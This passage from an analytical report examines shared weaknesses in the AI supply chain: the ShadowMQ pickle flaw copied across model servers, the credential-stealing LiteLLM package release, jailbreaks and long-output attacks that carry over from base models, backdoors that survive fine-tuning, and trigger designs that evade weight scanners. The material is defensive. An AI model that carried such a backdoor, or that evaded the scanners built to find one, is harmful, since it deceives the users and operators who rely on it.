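Companies also need software to run their finished models and answer users' requests. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks, found a serious flaw in Meta's Llama Stack. The software received messages over a network without checking who sent them and read them using *pickle*, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run their own code on the server.

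Meta fixed the flaw, but Oligo then found almost the same code in several other products. Oligo named the pattern *ShadowMQ* and published its findings in November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The table shows how the developers had responded by then.

| Software | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Fix in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Fix in May 2025 |
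| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Fix in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Fix in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | No fix |

Oligo attributes the spread to developers reusing one another's code. The evidence is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and for Max Server, which borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives less detail about how NVIDIA's software got the flaw. NVIDIA's programmers may have copied it or made the same mistake independently, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did. The messaging library these products all use has a convenient function for reading pickled messages, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about the danger.

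The fixes spread more slowly than the flaw had. vLLM fixed it seven months after Meta did, and SGLang still had problems six months after that.

SGLang lists xAI, NVIDIA, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among its adopters, so companies with very different models could have had the same flaw in their servers. Oligo also found thousands of connections of this kind open to the internet, some clearly on working AI servers, but it didn't count how many ran the vulnerable code. Oligo has a commercial interest in such findings, but four of the developers issued fixes for this one.

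Training a different model would not have helped anyone here. Using different serving software would have helped only if its code had a different origin, which is hard to judge from a product's name or owner. Max Server and SGLang come from separate developers, but both contained code from vLLM.

Signed files would not have helped either, because the flawed code was genuine. With a record of where each piece of code came from, SGLang's developers would have known that a fix to vLLM probably concerned them too. Scanning works well once somebody understands the flaw, since a program can search for the unsafe function by name.

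### A malicious update to a popular package

Attackers can also put harmful code into a package. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application send requests to models from many companies. A business might use it to avoid depending on any one model, but would then depend on LiteLLM to reach all of them.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that its developers used to check for security problems when they prepared new versions. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages, this exposed a token, a kind of password, for publishing packages.

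LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers seem to have skipped the project's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. The first appeared on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC. Both versions searched the victim's computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

FutureSearch writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that its team was the first to report the malicious package. PyPI received the report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

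Other accounts give smaller numbers. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported just over 40,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more convincing because they come from the operator of the index and are consistent with each other. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would allow only about 68,000 downloads, even if every user got a malicious version. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, though, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

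PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. The rest had *pinned* an older one, meaning they had told the installer exactly which version to use, and were not affected. Neither were customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged server, which pins its components. The variety of versions in use limited the damage here, but a variety of AI models would have made no difference.

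The attackers could use stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of the victims' packages, and so reach the next group of victims. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. Three days later it hit Telnyx, a package for telephone services. The targets had little in common technically, but each could give the attackers credentials for another.

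### What package safeguards do

PyPI recommends several safeguards that stop different parts of this attack. One is a *lock file*, which records the exact version of each package and its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. A lock file made before the attack protects the user, but one that recorded the malicious version does not, because the malicious package would match its recorded hash.

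A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore very new releases. A three-day cooldown would have been enough here, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours. But a cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them, and it only works if somebody examines the new release while everyone else waits.

PyPI also encourages projects to replace permanent publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. Projects that do this can attach a signed statement, called an *attestation*, to show that a release came from their usual process. The attackers seem to have bypassed LiteLLM's process, so a missing attestation could have warned users. But an attacker who took over the release process could still produce a malicious package with a valid attestation. LiteLLM has since adopted the new publishing method and begun signing its packaged servers.

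### What a model inherits from its base

A base model can pass its weaknesses to every product built on it, even those with different names. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its developers take another model's parameters and then train, compress or merge them. Sharing only an architecture or code does not count. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), a derived model keeps its base model's way of dividing up text, most of its knowledge and associations, and possibly its memorised data and backdoors.

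Jailbreaks can also carry over from a base model to further-trained versions of it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks on several public language models using the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, then tested them on five further-trained versions of each model without querying those versions beforehand. In every case, jailbreaks built on a version's own base model worked significantly better than those built on unrelated bases. The researchers could also partly predict, from the base model's representations alone, which jailbreaks would carry over, so an attacker could choose promising ones before a company releases its product.

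Later training can matter more than the base model. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied inputs that make a model keep writing for a very long time, which wastes its owner's computing power. Inputs built on a Llama model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also worked on Qwen models trained on the same answers. They carried over less well between models in a single family and hardly worked on newer, unrelated models. The weakness seems to have come from the shared later training, so changing only the base model would not have removed it.

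These two results suggest that a company needs to know where a weakness came from to tell which difference will help. A different base should stop weaknesses that come from the base, and different later training should stop those that come from later training. A company that changes only one remains exposed to weaknesses from the other. A shared base also makes it easier for hidden traits to pass between models through distillation, and for an attacker to reuse a list of damaging bit flips.

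Planted backdoors can also survive a customer's own training. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it reveal its private instructions, then trained the model on clean data to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so a customer would not have noticed the backdoor by checking accuracy.

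This test covered one backdoor and one new task, and other combinations could turn out differently. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies backdoors that attackers write directly into a model's parameters. It argues that researchers should test whether a backdoor persists through later training rather than assume that it does.

### How many companies share a base

It is hard to know how many products share a base model, because companies don't have to disclose what they built on. In March 2026, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent.

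Both companies and the delivery company DoorDash appear in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also warned that a company can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

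This is a political source. The Republican chairs of the two committees wrote its foreword, and its announcement is titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Some of the evidence comes from classified briefings that outsiders can't check. The three companies are useful examples, but they don't show how common the practice is.

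*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens Americans requested in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. This could understate the use of open models, because companies can also run them privately, or overstate it, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models. This is the report's broadest figure, but it covers many different models, so it doesn't show what share of products would fail together if one base model had a backdoor.

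Uren finds the report vague about security and points out that hidden flaws are a risk with any AI system, wherever it comes from. How far an attack can spread depends on how many products use the same base model, so replacing Chinese models with a single popular American one would leave the exposure just as large.

The report also says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distil American models. *ThinkTrap* found that models trained on the same answers can share weaknesses, so if the report is right, a business that uses one Chinese and one American model may have less diversity than it thinks.

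### Checking a base model before using it

DoorDash told the committees that it checks the hashes of model files and allows only secure file formats. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the developer released, and a secure format can prevent the file from running hidden code when someone loads it, which is a risk with pickle files. Neither check can find a backdoor that the model learned in training. DoorDash also treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which could limit the harm from an undetected backdoor.

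If there were a record of which base model each product uses, companies could check whether they are affected when someone discovers a flaw in a base. The record would not make any product safer by itself. Without such records, the companies that sell derived models may know about the flaw while their customers do not.

Scanning a model's parameters can find some backdoors. This is easiest when the user has a trusted earlier copy, which *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* notes can be compared directly with the current one. A company that downloads a base model from its only source has no such copy, and a comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was there from the start, because both copies would contain it.

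*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tries to recover the trigger itself from the weights of a fine-tuned model. The researchers fixed their method in advance and tested it on new triggers and new architectures. They also ran four tests on SmolLM2, a small open model, using backdoors designed to evade the scan. Each time, the scan missed the same two models, a quarter of the total, which shared a trigger design but had different random starts. If many companies relied on this scanner, an attacker who found a trigger design it misses could get past all of them.
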